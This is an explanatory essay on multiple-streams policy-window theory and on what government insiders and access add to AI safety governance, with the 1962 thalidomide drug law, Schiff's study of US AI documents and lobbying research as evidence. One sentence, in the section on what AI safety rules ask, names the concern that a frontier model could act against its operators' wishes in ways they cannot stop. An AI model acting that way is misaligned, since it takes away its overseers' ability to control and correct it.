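# Insider access and policy windows in AI safety governance

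## What is a policy window, and who counts as an insider?

A policy window is a short period in which decision-makers are ready and able to adopt a proposal for dealing with a problem. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about how subjects come to the attention of the US federal government. AI safety governance is the laws, agencies and agreements governments use to try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of it is recent. Many governments first took up the subject in the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

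People who want AI safety rules disagree about how to get them. Some try to place knowledgeable people in government posts, or build contacts with officials, well before a policy window opens, so that somebody can act when it does. Others work from outside government to influence the public, the press and the courts. The value of the inside approach depends on how windows work and on what a person in government can do during one. Kingdon's model, usually called multiple-streams theory, is the common starting point for thinking about both.

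### Three streams

Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He took his core idea from the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), which describes organisations where problems, solutions and decision-makers drift separately and meet partly by chance. On this view, policy-making looks like solutions in search of a suitable problem, as *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) puts it, and rarely starts with a problem and proceeds to the best answer.

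Officials in this model have too many issues and too little time. They also face ambiguity, meaning they can reasonably see the same facts in several ways. Herweg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which officials can treat as a matter of public health, civil rights or the economy. More data would not settle which of these it is. An official's view of a problem therefore depends partly on who explained it, which is the main reason to expect access to matter.

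Kingdon separated three streams of activity, each with its own participants and its own pace.

The problem stream concerns which bad conditions people in government come to see as their responsibility. A condition can get their attention when an indicator such as a death rate or an unemployment figure gets worse, when feedback shows that an existing programme is failing, or when there is a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm or near-harm. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, gives one slow example and one fast one. American doctors reported a rise in opioid deaths over years in the early 2000s, whereas Hurricane Katrina exposed the country's poor disaster planning within days in 2005. After Katrina, Congress let the federal emergency agency move supplies before a storm without waiting for a request.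 A condition becomes a "problem" only when somebody frames it as one and persuades officials to accept the frame. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls people who do this problem brokers.

In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, academics, legislative staff and think tank analysts work on proposals. They may spend years on an idea before anyone in power wants it. They circulate drafts, combine them, drop parts, and get each other used to the ideas, a process that Kingdon called softening up. Most ideas don't survive it. According to Herweg and colleagues, an idea is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible, the government can afford it, it fits the specialists' values, and it has some chance of winning a majority.

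The politics stream covers who holds office, what organised interests want, and what politicians believe the public mood to be, which matters more than the actual mood. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews a study by Daniel Schiff, which found that social media discussion of the economic side of AI shaped the agenda of the US Congress. Discussion of AI ethics did not, although members of Congress were paying more attention to ethics at the time.

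Change becomes likely when somebody joins a recognised problem to a ready proposal at a moment when the politics allow it. Kingdon called this coupling and the people who attempt it policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) defines them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in pursuing a change. They need not work for the government, but many do, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) points out that they have other identities in and around government.

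Herweg and colleagues add the condition that no proposal reaches the agenda unless at least one person in an elected leadership position, such as the relevant minister, actively supports it and tries to assemble a majority. The theory in its current form therefore assumes at least one insider. It leaves open how much depends on other insiders, such as the adviser who briefed the minister, the official who had already drafted a proposal, or the lobbyist who got a meeting.

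### How windows open and close

A window can open in the problem stream, when an indicator worsens sharply or a crisis occurs, or in the politics stream, when a government changes or the public mood seems to shift. It cannot open in the policy stream, because refining a proposal, for however long, does not create an opportunity to adopt it. The argument an entrepreneur has to make also depends on why the window opened. After a crisis, the entrepreneur has to show that the proposal would fix what went wrong, while after an election, they have to show that it belongs in the new government's programme and may have to find a problem for it to solve.

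Some windows open on a schedule. Elections and annual budgets recur, and laws with an expiry date come up for renewal. Others follow an air crash or a freak election result. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted Kingdon's examples into four types by where they start and how far institutions fix their timing:

| Type of window | What opens it | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
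| Routine political | A scheduled event, such as an election or a budget | High |
| Discretionary political | An individual politician's decision to take up an issue | Lower |
| Spillover problem | A related issue for which a window is already open | Lower |
| Random problem | A crisis or accident | Low |

Kingdon thought that scheduled windows dominated in the United States, and Howlett's study of six issues in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992 also showed fairly regular cycles. The difference between scheduled and unpredictable windows matters for anyone deciding where to place people. An outsider who knows that a law expires in two years can use that time to write a proposal, find allies and ask for meetings. After an accident, there may be only a few weeks, and officials will tend to call people they already know. If insiders have a special advantage, it should be largest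 in unpredictable windows.

Kingdon's account stops once a proposal is on the agenda, but later writers have added a second stage. Herweg and colleagues call this stage the decision window, in which a political leader has to assemble the votes through package deals, concessions or manipulation. Signé cites a revision by Øvald (2024), in which the first stage produces only a commitment to do something and the bargaining determines the content. A scientist who can explain a hazard well may be very useful in the first stage but nearly useless in the second, when the person needed is someone who knows what a wavering committee member wants in return for a vote.

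Kingdon called open windows "small and scarce". According to SuperSummary's account of his reasons, a window can close because participants feel they have dealt with the issue, even if they have only passed something minor, because they have tried and failed and are unwilling to put in more effort, or because the event that opened it passes out of the news. Kingdon also mentioned changes of personnel and the lack of a proposal to adopt. For example, support for new gun laws in the United States can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to the textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges. Few legislatures can write and pass a serious bill from nothing in a month, so an existing draft is very useful at such a time, as is someone who knows where to find it.

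### Post, access and influence

Discussions of insiders often treat posts, access and influence as the same thing, though a person can have one without another. A post is a job in government, whether elected, appointed, career or temporary, and an insider is anyone who holds one. Access is the ability to reach a decision-maker and get a hearing. A person has influence when the government decides something different from what it would have decided without them.

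A junior analyst in a transport ministry whose memos never leave her unit has a government post but neither access nor influence. The head of an airline who gets an hour with the minister but doesn't change his plans has only access. If a researcher at a provincial university publishes figures on lorry accidents, and a legislator's assistant finds them and a speed limit follows, the researcher has had influence without a government post or ever meeting anyone in government.

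Posts are easy to observe because governments publish lists of them. Access also leaves traces in visitor logs and lobbying registers. Influence is harder to observe, because identifying it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. An official may draft every word of a regulation and still have little influence on it, if a colleague would have drafted much the same text. The people best placed to describe their own influence usually have reasons to overstate it, or sometimes to hide it.

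Insiders also differ a good deal in what they can do during a window:

- Senior appointees, such as agency heads and White House advisers, owe their jobs to an elected leader. They can put a proposal in front of the person who decides. They usually leave when that person does, and sometimes sooner.
- Career officials stay through changes of government. They remember which proposals failed last time and why. Some also hold a legal power of their own, such as the power to refuse a licence.
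- Legislative staff work for elected members or for committees. They draft bills, choose witnesses for hearings and negotiate wording, all without a vote.
- Secondees and fellows come on loan, often for a year or two, from a university, a company or a charity. They supply knowledge that the government lacks. If the home institution or a donor pays the salary, one can fairly ask whose priorities they bring with them.

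Outsiders with access are a separate group that includes lobbyists, company heads, well-known academics and former officials. They can matter more than most people on the list above. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they are active in every stream at once. The companies promote some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research.

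Insiders have some control over procedure, which even a rich outsider may lack. Johannesson and Qvist (2020), whose work Signé also summarises, identified three ways in which policy entrepreneurs shape a decision before anyone formally takes it. Entrepreneurs regulate who takes part, to neutralise opponents. They divide the subject into specialised pieces, so that few people examine the controversial part. And they advance in small steps, each of which commits the decision-makers a little further before the full scope is visible. These tactics work best for people who help design the process, which in practice means insiders or those they have invited in. Outsiders who are shut out of one forum can instead take the issue to another, for instance from the national government to a state, or from a legislature to a court. Baumgartner and Jones named this venue shopping.

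### The drug amendments of 1962

The American drug law of 1962 illustrates most of these mechanisms. The popular account of the law makes a hero of one insider but credits her for the wrong thing.

By the late 1950s, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was pressing for reform of the drug industry on grounds of monopoly and price, according to The Clinical Times' *Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments*. He chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, which gave him a staff and the power to hold hearings. His 1961 bill dealt with patents and prices and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The industry opposed it, and by the early summer of 1962 it had stalled in the form he wanted. In Kingdon's terms, he was a well-placed entrepreneur who had a finished proposal but not yet a problem that frightened people.

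In September 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. The application was one of the first assignments given to Frances Kelsey, a career official whom the agency had just hired as a medical officer. Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, an anniversary article for the FDA, notes that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. The agency's powers were limited, but it could refuse a drug on safety grounds. According to Global Health NOW, Kelsey distrusted the company's data and pushed for more. Then doctors in Europe traced severe birth defects to thalidomide, and the company withdrew its application. Global Health NOW dates the withdrawal to late 1961, but the more usual date is March 1962.

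The European findings did not immediately open a policy window in Washington, and Kefauver's bill gained nothing from them for more than half a year. On 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA officer had kept the drug off the American market, and the public learned how narrowly the country had escaped the disaster abroad. Kefauver "saw an opening", in the words of RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. He and Representative Oren Harris took the amendments through Congress, and President Kennedy signed them on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

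The resulting law fitted the scandal rather loosely. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's own historian, explains that the law's best-known provision required companies to show substantial evidence that a new drug worked, in addition to the existing requirement to show that it was safe. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and Kelsey already had the power to refuse unsafe drugs. Congress attached a solution from Kefauver's bill to a problem that had arisen separately, which is an example of coupling. Kefauver had started with measures on patents and prices, but those did not survive.

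Kelsey had a very large influence over thalidomide itself. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number of affected babies at more than 2,500 in Germany and 17 in the United States. But while a reviewer could block sales, she had little say over what a company gave doctors as an experiment. About 20,000 American patients had taken thalidomide in an unregulated clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

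Kelsey's influence over the law is much harder to establish. Clarke writes that the legislation might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two congressmen. That is fair to the congressmen, but it cannot be right about Kelsey as it stands, because Kefauver's campaign began before she had seen the file. She did supply the story that made a foreign disaster into an American one. Yet if she had approved the drug, thousands of American families might have been demanding a law, and Congress would hardly have been slower to act, so it is unclear whether her refusal made legislation more or less likely.

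The thalidomide disaster probably explains the timing of the amendments. Half a century later, Hamburg, then head of the FDA, described them in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* simply as Congress's response to the birth of thousands of malformed children. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* records that West Germany and Britain also reformed their drug laws after thalidomide. They had no figure like Kefauver or Kelsey, so some American reform was likely in any case. Kefauver mostly influenced the content. Without his bill, a hurried Congress might well have tightened the safety rules but waited another decade to address whether drugs work.

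### What AI safety rules ask, and who decides

The AI rules discussed here cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters of the rules worry most that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that it could act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. The rules mostly require developers to look for these dangers and disclose what they find. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies with the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Neither law makes a company wait for official approval before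 it releases a model, so AI officials under these laws lack the power that made Kelsey so effective, which was to keep a product off the market by asking for more data.

Several kinds of institution make AI policy, and each gives a different kind of insider a chance to influence it. The US Congress and state legislatures pass statutes, as do the European Parliament and the governments of the member countries, acting together. Presidents and governors can sign or veto bills, and a president can also direct federal agencies by executive order, without a vote. Agencies then fill in the details. The European Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. In the United States, a unit of the Commerce Department tests frontier models; it was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It began by testing under voluntary agreements with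 developers, so its early staff held government posts and had considerable access to the companies, but had no authority to stop a release.

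## How well do the theory and its claims about policy entrepreneurs stand up to tests?

Researchers have applied multiple-streams theory hundreds of times, but few designed studies that could have shown it to be wrong. Most of the evidence on policy entrepreneurs describes people who succeeded, and very little of it separates those who held government posts from those who did not. This leaves a good deal of doubt about how much an insider adds when a policy window opens.

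### Kingdon's own evidence

Kingdon split his interviews fairly evenly between health and transport policy. He held them in four successive years, so he could watch subjects rise and fall in Washington without relying entirely on people's memories. He also wrote 23 case studies, covering ideas that caught on, such as airline deregulation, and ideas that didn't. He judged policy entrepreneurs to have been very or somewhat important in 15 of the 23 and unimportant in only three.

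Kingdon's count of 15 cases out of 23 is weaker evidence than it looks. He made the judgements himself, knowing how each case had turned out. An idea that someone pushed for ten years without anyone in government noticing had little chance of being among the 23. Kingdon also used "entrepreneur" for senators, civil servants and lobbyists, so the 15 cases don't show whether holding a government post helped.

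Health and transport may also be poor guides to AI. Both had large federal programmes, established congressional committees and professional lobbies by the 1970s. AI safety had almost none of this when ChatGPT came out.

### Hundreds of loose applications

In 2016, Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed more than 300 journal articles from 2000 to 2013 that used the theory, most of them qualitative case studies. They complained that the writers used the same vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts", a line that DeLeo and colleagues quote. One researcher might call the month after an accident a window, and another might use the word for a decade of growing concern. Readers can't combine the results of such studies, because the studies are about different things.

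DeLeo and colleagues updated the review for 2014 to 2022. They found 3,459 English-language articles that cited the theory, nearly double the earlier number, but only 334 of them, just under 10%, stated in their abstracts that they applied or tested it. About two thirds of the 334 were on health, governance or the environment. Technology policy was one of several fields, including agriculture and emergency services, that together made up another 19%.

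Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, described the theory's success as "built on shaky foundations", because most scholars apply it superficially. The theory is attractive partly because researchers can easily sort the history of almost any law into its three streams of problems, proposals and politics. The result is tidy and often informative, but it doesn't test the theory, because the sorting would work just as well if the theory were false.

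Some writers have responded to gaps in the theory by adding streams. Signé describes a version with a fourth, "social" stream for media and public opinion, another with two extra streams for procedure and existing policy instruments, and several with a stream for technology. Each addition may be realistic, but a theory with four or five streams rules out fewer possible histories than one with three.

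Rival theories explain many of the same cases. Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, which Signé also reviews, attributes the long periods in which most policies hardly change to a settled group that controls both how people see an issue and who has access to the officials deciding it. Change comes when newcomers break that control. On this account, access matters a great deal, but long-serving insiders are often the people preventing change. A case in which a new group gained access and the law changed is consistent with both theories, so choosing between them requires a more careful comparison.

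### Identifying a window before the law passes

The most serious objection is that researchers usually identify windows in a way that makes "laws pass when windows are open" true by definition. They start with a law that passed, look back at the events before it, and call that period the window. In the thalidomide case, it seems natural to say that a window opened with the newspaper story of July 1962, rather than with the European findings months earlier, because a law followed the story. If Kefauver's bill had died in committee that August, historians would probably say that no window opened in July.

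Focusing events raise the same difficulty. Petridou and colleagues accept that nobody can know beforehand whether an event will be one, because the term refers to the event's later effect. To avoid this problem, one of them, Thomas Birkland, had earlier defined a *potential* focusing event by features that are visible at the time. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, it affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. A researcher can list every such event and then count how many had any effect.

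Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer have restated the whole theory as a set of hypotheses. One is that a proposal which fails the usual tests in the policy stream, such as feasibility and cost, is much less likely to reach the agenda. Another is that entirely new ideas have better prospects where the specialists in a field are poorly connected. The hypothesis that matters most for insiders is that, during an open window, entrepreneurs are more likely to succeed if they are more persistent and have more access to the core policymakers. According to Signé, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) likewise proposed measuring an entrepreneur's effectiveness by persistence, access to centres of power and skill at building coalitions.

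This is an improvement, although some of the hypotheses are much easier to test than others. The one on windows in the problem stream is hard to test because it only lists Kingdon's triggers (indicators, focusing events and feedback). At any time, some indicator is changing and some programme is disappointing people, so a researcher who looks hard enough will find a trigger for any law.

The access hypothesis is better, provided that the researcher measures access before the decision and from something other than the outcome, such as a record of meetings. If the only evidence that an adviser had access to the minister is that the minister did what the adviser wanted, the argument is circular. The hypotheses are also about what is more or less likely, so a single case can't refute them, and most researchers in this field study single cases.

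A fair test would identify the policy windows first. A researcher could list every change of government and every accident above a certain death toll over thirty years, note which proposals were ready at each point and who was backing them, and only then look up which ones became law. Howlett's work on the Canadian parliament comes closer to this than most, because the windows he studied include elections and budgets, which happen whether or not anything passes. But he studied what politicians paid attention to rather than what they adopted.

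### Decisions without a worked-out proposal

Governments sometimes act in an emergency when no specialist has a finished plan, although Kingdon thought that a window can close simply because nobody has a proposal to adopt. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) argue that his theory does not explain such emergency action well, because he assumed that officials have too much information and too many options. Hemesath and Wenzelburger call this interpretative ambiguity, and they use the term epistemic ambiguity for cases in which officials facing a new hazard may have too little information even to know what to measure.

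One example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows whether the change is temporary, what caused it or which neighbourhoods are at risk, so there is no point in asking which plan is cheapest. After some months of measurements, the city may know that one district is in danger. People then begin a more familiar argument about whether to build a sea wall or restrict housing, and whether the measurements are reliable. On this view, more knowledge changes the kind of disagreement and may well intensify it.

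When officials know very little about an issue and the public wants action, Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect them to adopt "ad-hoc solutions", which are either general rules of thumb, such as restricting something until someone shows it is safe, or measures copied from another field. Their examples are Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops and early rules on nanotechnology. If the public is not alarmed, they expect officials to do nothing, because politicians can fail in many ways when they act on a poorly understood issue.

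In their amended hypotheses, a proposal that fails the usual tests can still reach the agenda if it offers a stopgap under epistemic ambiguity, and a window can open because a credible person has made the uncertainty itself alarming. They say these amendments rest on argument and still need testing.

The amendment makes the theory harder to test. The original theory implied that a government without a ready proposal would probably do nothing, so a government that acted anyway was evidence against it. The amended version is consistent with both outcomes. To test it, a researcher has to first establish how uncertain the situation was, and only then look at what the government did. Hemesath and Wenzelburger suggest measuring uncertainty by the extent of disagreement among experts, the lack of scientific data, the newness of the phenomenon and the number of references to uncertainty in the media.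 Frontier AI in 2023 would easily count as uncertain on most of these measures, since leading researchers were disagreeing in public about whether it was dangerous at all.

If they are right, having a draft bill ready is less useful for a novel hazard than for a familiar one, and a reputation for sound judgement is more useful. Officials who can't assess a claim about a new technology have to decide whose word to take. That favours someone they already know and trust, who may be a government colleague or a professor with no government post. Relying on trust also increases the damage if the trusted person is wrong.

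### Counting only the successes

Studies of policy entrepreneurs usually begin with a change in policy and look for whoever brought it about. They rarely cover people who worked hard for proposals that failed. This selection bias can make the evidence support the opposite of the correct conclusion.

Suppose a legislature considers 1,000 proposals and adopts 50. The table shows two hypothetical versions of this case. A "backed" proposal is one that a well-placed insider pushed for.

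| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Backed proposals | 800 | 20 |
| Backed proposals adopted | 40 (5%) | 10 (50%) |
| Other proposals | 200 | 980 |
| Other proposals adopted | 10 (5%) | 40 (4%) |
| Share of adopted proposals that had an insider's backing | 80% | 20% |

An insider's backing made no difference to a proposal's chances in version A, where almost every proposal had it. In version B, backed proposals were about twelve times as likely to pass as the others. Someone who studied only the 50 successes would conclude the opposite, that insiders were crucial in version A and marginal in version B. Kingdon's figure of 15 out of 23 is like the bottom row of the table, and we can't calculate the rows above from it.

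Even the full figures for version B would leave room for doubt, because part of the gap between 50% and 4% could come from insiders backing proposals that already looked likely to pass. Officials have good reason to choose such proposals, since they have limited time and reputations to protect.

Michael Mintrom's 1997 study of school choice is the best-known attempt at a better test. School choice policies let parents pick a school instead of accepting the one assigned to their address. Mintrom covered 48 American states from 1987 to 1992, including those that did nothing. He used event-history analysis, a statistical method that estimates the chance that a state that has not yet acted will do so in a given year. The method can account for other conditions, such as opposition from teachers' unions or the example of neighbouring states. Mintrom found that the presence of a policy entrepreneur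 significantly raised the chances that a legislature would consider school choice and that it would approve it.

This is much stronger evidence than a collection of success stories, but it has weaknesses. Mintrom identified the entrepreneurs by surveying people who followed education policy in each state, who may more easily remember an advocate whose bill made progress. Entrepreneurs may also appear where conditions are already promising. And the main result concerns entrepreneurs in general, so we can't tell from it whether a legislator or official in that role did better than a campaigner or businessman.

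Literature reviews cannot correct for failures that the original researchers left out. In a 2020 systematic review of three decades of articles on policy entrepreneurs, Neta Frisch Aviram, Nissim Cohen and Itai Beeri identified three characteristics: building trust, persuading others, and social acuity, meaning skill at reading people and situations. These quite plausibly help. But without a matching group of people who failed, one can't tell whether successful entrepreneurs have more social acuity than unsuccessful ones, or whether anyone who spends years in politics tends to have it.

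Petridou and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on crises. In August 2023 they searched for journal articles on policy entrepreneurs and crisis, and found 71. They describe only one as an account of an entrepreneur failing, and they call such accounts rare. That article is Patrick Dunleavy's 1990 analysis of the Westland affair, a British political crisis over the rescue of a helicopter manufacturer. The entrepreneur was Michael Heseltine, who as Secretary of State for Defence had about as good a post as an insider can hold. He wanted a European rescue, lost the argument to colleagues who preferred an American one, and resigned from the cabinet in January 1986.

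They chose the six cases in their own book to generate hypotheses, not to fill the gap. They sorted the cases by whether the crisis developed quickly or slowly, and by whether the entrepreneurs looked for an opportunity or reacted to pressure. That is a sensible use of six cases, but it can't show how often entrepreneurs succeed.

They also mention scholars' awkward habit of using entrepreneurs to explain whatever structural factors don't, which makes entrepreneurs look most important in the cases researchers understand least. For example, a researcher who finds that the economy, election results and public opinion don't account for a new law might credit an energetic person who was around at the time.

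### Do insiders do better than outsiders?

There is little direct evidence on this, partly because the theory is vague about who does what. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, point out that describing streams that "flow and interact" leaves out the people doing the work. They propose assigning a different group to each stream. Communities of experts define problems, groups attached to a particular policy tool (emissions trading, for instance) develop solutions, and coalitions of political allies fight over what to adopt. If that is right, "insider" is too broad a category to compare with "outsider", because a seconded scientist and a minister's political adviser both hold government posts but do different jobs and would fail for different reasons.

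The closest thing to a general finding comes from Paul Cairney and Michael Jones, who reviewed major applications of the theory and concluded that entrepreneurs are best understood as "well-informed and well-connected insiders" (quoted by Mukherjee and Howlett). "Insiders" here seems to mean people with good connections, whether or not they have a government job. The conclusion doesn't show that connections cause success, because it describes people whom other researchers had already chosen to call entrepreneurs. Cairney and Jones also limit the claim, adding that such people can do no more than their environment allows and comparing them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

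A country's constitution is part of the environment in which policy entrepreneurs work. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, bring together case studies from Europe, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and argue that formal and informal rules limit who can act as an entrepreneur. Where power is concentrated and few bodies can block a decision, people in the executive have the advantage in defining what counts as a problem. If the bureaucracy is centralised and well insulated from elections, career officials may have the advantage instead. Where power is divided and many bodies hold a veto, small groups outside the executive can compete.

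A post in a British ministry may differ considerably in value from one in an American federal agency. An American campaigner who gets nowhere in Washington can try California's state government, while a British one has fewer alternatives. The evidence comes from selected cases and has the usual limits, but the conclusion seems right. Pooling the two countries to estimate the average value of a government post would therefore produce a number that describes neither.

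### What US officials wrote about AI before ChatGPT

The most detailed application of the theory to AI examines how the US federal government thought about AI before the present wave of lawmaking. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI, totalling around 2,300 pages, that the government published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020 and later collected on its website. In each paragraph, he marked every mention of a problem, solution, focusing event or indicator. He sorted most of these into "traditional" ones, about the economy, security and technical progress, and "transformative" ones, about social and ethical concerns.

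Officials rarely mentioned harmful events. Nearly 96% of the focusing events they mentioned were traditional, which included technical advances, moves by rival countries, and games (such as a computer beating a human champion). Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest. The press had already reported on wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes, but the documents included very little of this. They also barely mentioned the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

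The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. Together with the shortage of skilled workers, the need for better-performing systems, and security, it made up 44% of all mentions of problems. Five ethical concerns, including fairness, human rights and value alignment (roughly, whether AI systems act on the values people intend), together made up about 16%. Schiff counted safety separately, as a hybrid, because officials tended to discuss it as a condition for public trust or national advantage and seldom as a risk of people getting hurt.

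The solutions followed the same pattern. Four of them made up 53% of the total: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and training. Risk assessment, technical standards, reporting and transparency came next, and these are close to what the AI laws of 2024 and 2025 require of frontier developers. That fits Kingdon's view that ideas circulate for years before anyone adopts them. It would also fit other accounts, because these are standard regulatory tools in most industries.

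Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation, but it was the leading theme in only 12, against 40 for innovation. It tended to appear in introductions and mission statements and to get less attention in the specific measures. Schiff offers two explanations from the theory. Some ethical proposals, such as redistribution, went beyond what American policymakers would accept, and others did not yet look technically feasible. On the second point he quotes a 2019 document on AI standards, whose writers reported broad agreement that ethics should play a part but doubted that the science was ready. Hemesath and Wenzelburger's account would predict inaction here, because officials lacked knowledge and no alarming event was forcing them to act without it.

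The documents also suggest whom officials expected to consult. Experts appear in 57 of them and the public in 46, but only 24 propose any engagement with the public, and only 13 mention public opinion as something of interest. When officials planned to involve experts from government and industry, they often specified roles, institutions and even timetables. So the people likely to be consulted were identifiable well before ChatGPT.

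It is unclear from Schiff's study whether insider access made any difference. He coded all the texts himself, and they come mainly from the executive branch. He did not study private meetings or lobbying, and he notes that a lack of skilled entrepreneurs might explain the weak showing of ethics as well as anything else. Writing after the five years he studied, he also judged that the window for AI policy was "not yet closed". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a window as a short period, though it may have been good advice to campaigners.

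His later study of social media and the US Congress comes closer to a test, because it examines whose attention moved first. Signé reports that public attention to AI generally led policymakers' attention, whereas earlier research across many policy areas had found that the public played a weak role. Outsiders, at least in large numbers, apparently had some effect on what Congress noticed. However, the study is about the agenda and does not show who shaped the laws.

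Khanal and colleagues make a more radical argument about the big technology companies, which they call "super policy entrepreneurs". According to Signé, they argue that control of digital infrastructure increasingly lets these companies bring problems, proposals and politics together without waiting for a window. If so, timing would matter much less for them than for a small charity or a junior official. One way to test this would be to check whether AI measures the companies wanted passed more often than those they opposed when there had been no recent election, accident or scandal.

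## What is access worth, and how could the value of one more insider be estimated?

The best evidence on access comes from research on lobbyists and congressional staff, where public records let researchers count people who failed as well as those who succeeded. American lobbyists must register and report their activities and spending, and the US House of Representatives publishes its payroll. Economists and political scientists have used such records to estimate what a contact in Congress is worth to a client and how much difference aides make to an office. The studies are all American, most concern Congress, and none concerns AI. Different studies count meetings, fees or laws, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for the value of access.

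### Who gets a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomised field experiment on whether donors get better access to policymakers. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It randomly chose which offices to tell about the donations and which to tell only that the visitors were constituents. Because this choice was random, any systematic difference in which officials attended must come from the mention of donations.

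According to an article quoted by Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of offices offered ordinary constituents a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. When offices knew about the donations, senior people made themselves available three to four times as often. In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman describe the donors as run-of-the-mill people whom the offices did not already know, and they expect that big donors get much better access.

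The experiment measured access and doesn't show whether any member of Congress voted differently afterwards. The advantage may also not extend to all levels of government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no sign of it in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, which tested how municipalities in five states responded to freedom of information requests. But a records request is a poor stand-in for a meeting, because the law obliges officials to answer it and the answer takes up none of a politician's time.

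*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign clients, treats access as valuable mainly because it can lead to a role in the drafting and committee work where lobbyists influence policy. Legislators have little time, so they favour visitors who bring something they need, such as electoral support or information about policy. AI researchers without money may therefore still gain access if they know something an office needs and can't easily get elsewhere.

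The people officials rely on may also affect what those officials believe. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed senior congressional aides and found that they systematically misjudged opinion among their own constituents. Chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 91 offices estimated local support for five proposals, including the repeal of Obamacare (*How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, Columbia Magazine). The survey also found that aides who relied more on conservative and business groups had more skewed perceptions.

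This looks like influence, but aides with mistaken views could instead be seeking out groups that share them. The 91 offices are also only about a sixth of Congress. Still, Kingdon thought that politicians act on what they believe the public mood to be, and here the people who brief them were often wrong about it. An insider who says that voters don't care about AI safety may just be repeating what recent visitors said.

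### What clients pay for a connection

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked in a US senator's office. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated immediately fell by 24% and stayed down. The senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about, say, tax law, so the drop measures the value of the connection alone. A lobbyist who brought in $500,000 a year would lose $120,000 of it.

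A 2010 draft of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* put the drop in revenue at 21% and found that it was larger if the senator had more seniority and stronger committee assignments. Lobbyists who had worked for a House member lost revenue only if the member was senior or held certain committee posts, so clients apparently saw little value in a connection to an ordinary House member.

The remaining three quarters of the revenue must pay for something else, such as other contacts or expertise. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tried to separate connections from expertise by tracking lobbyists when politicians changed committees. If a politician moves from health to agriculture, a lobbyist who relies on expertise in health should keep lobbying about health. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew to the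 new subject. They also found a group of experts whom politicians of the opposite party listened to. Both connections and expertise mattered, but the paper's abstract reports a more consistent financial premium for connections.

Fees measure what clients will pay for access, which may differ from its effect on policy. A company may pay well for a meeting that changes nothing, or hire a former aide to learn what Congress is already likely to do. Still, the results suggest that a connection can lose much of its value when one politician leaves, while an expert whom both parties trust may keep some access after an election. That should matter to anyone planning a career around a policy window that may not open for ten years, even if the market pays less reliably for expertise than for connections.

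### Which side wins

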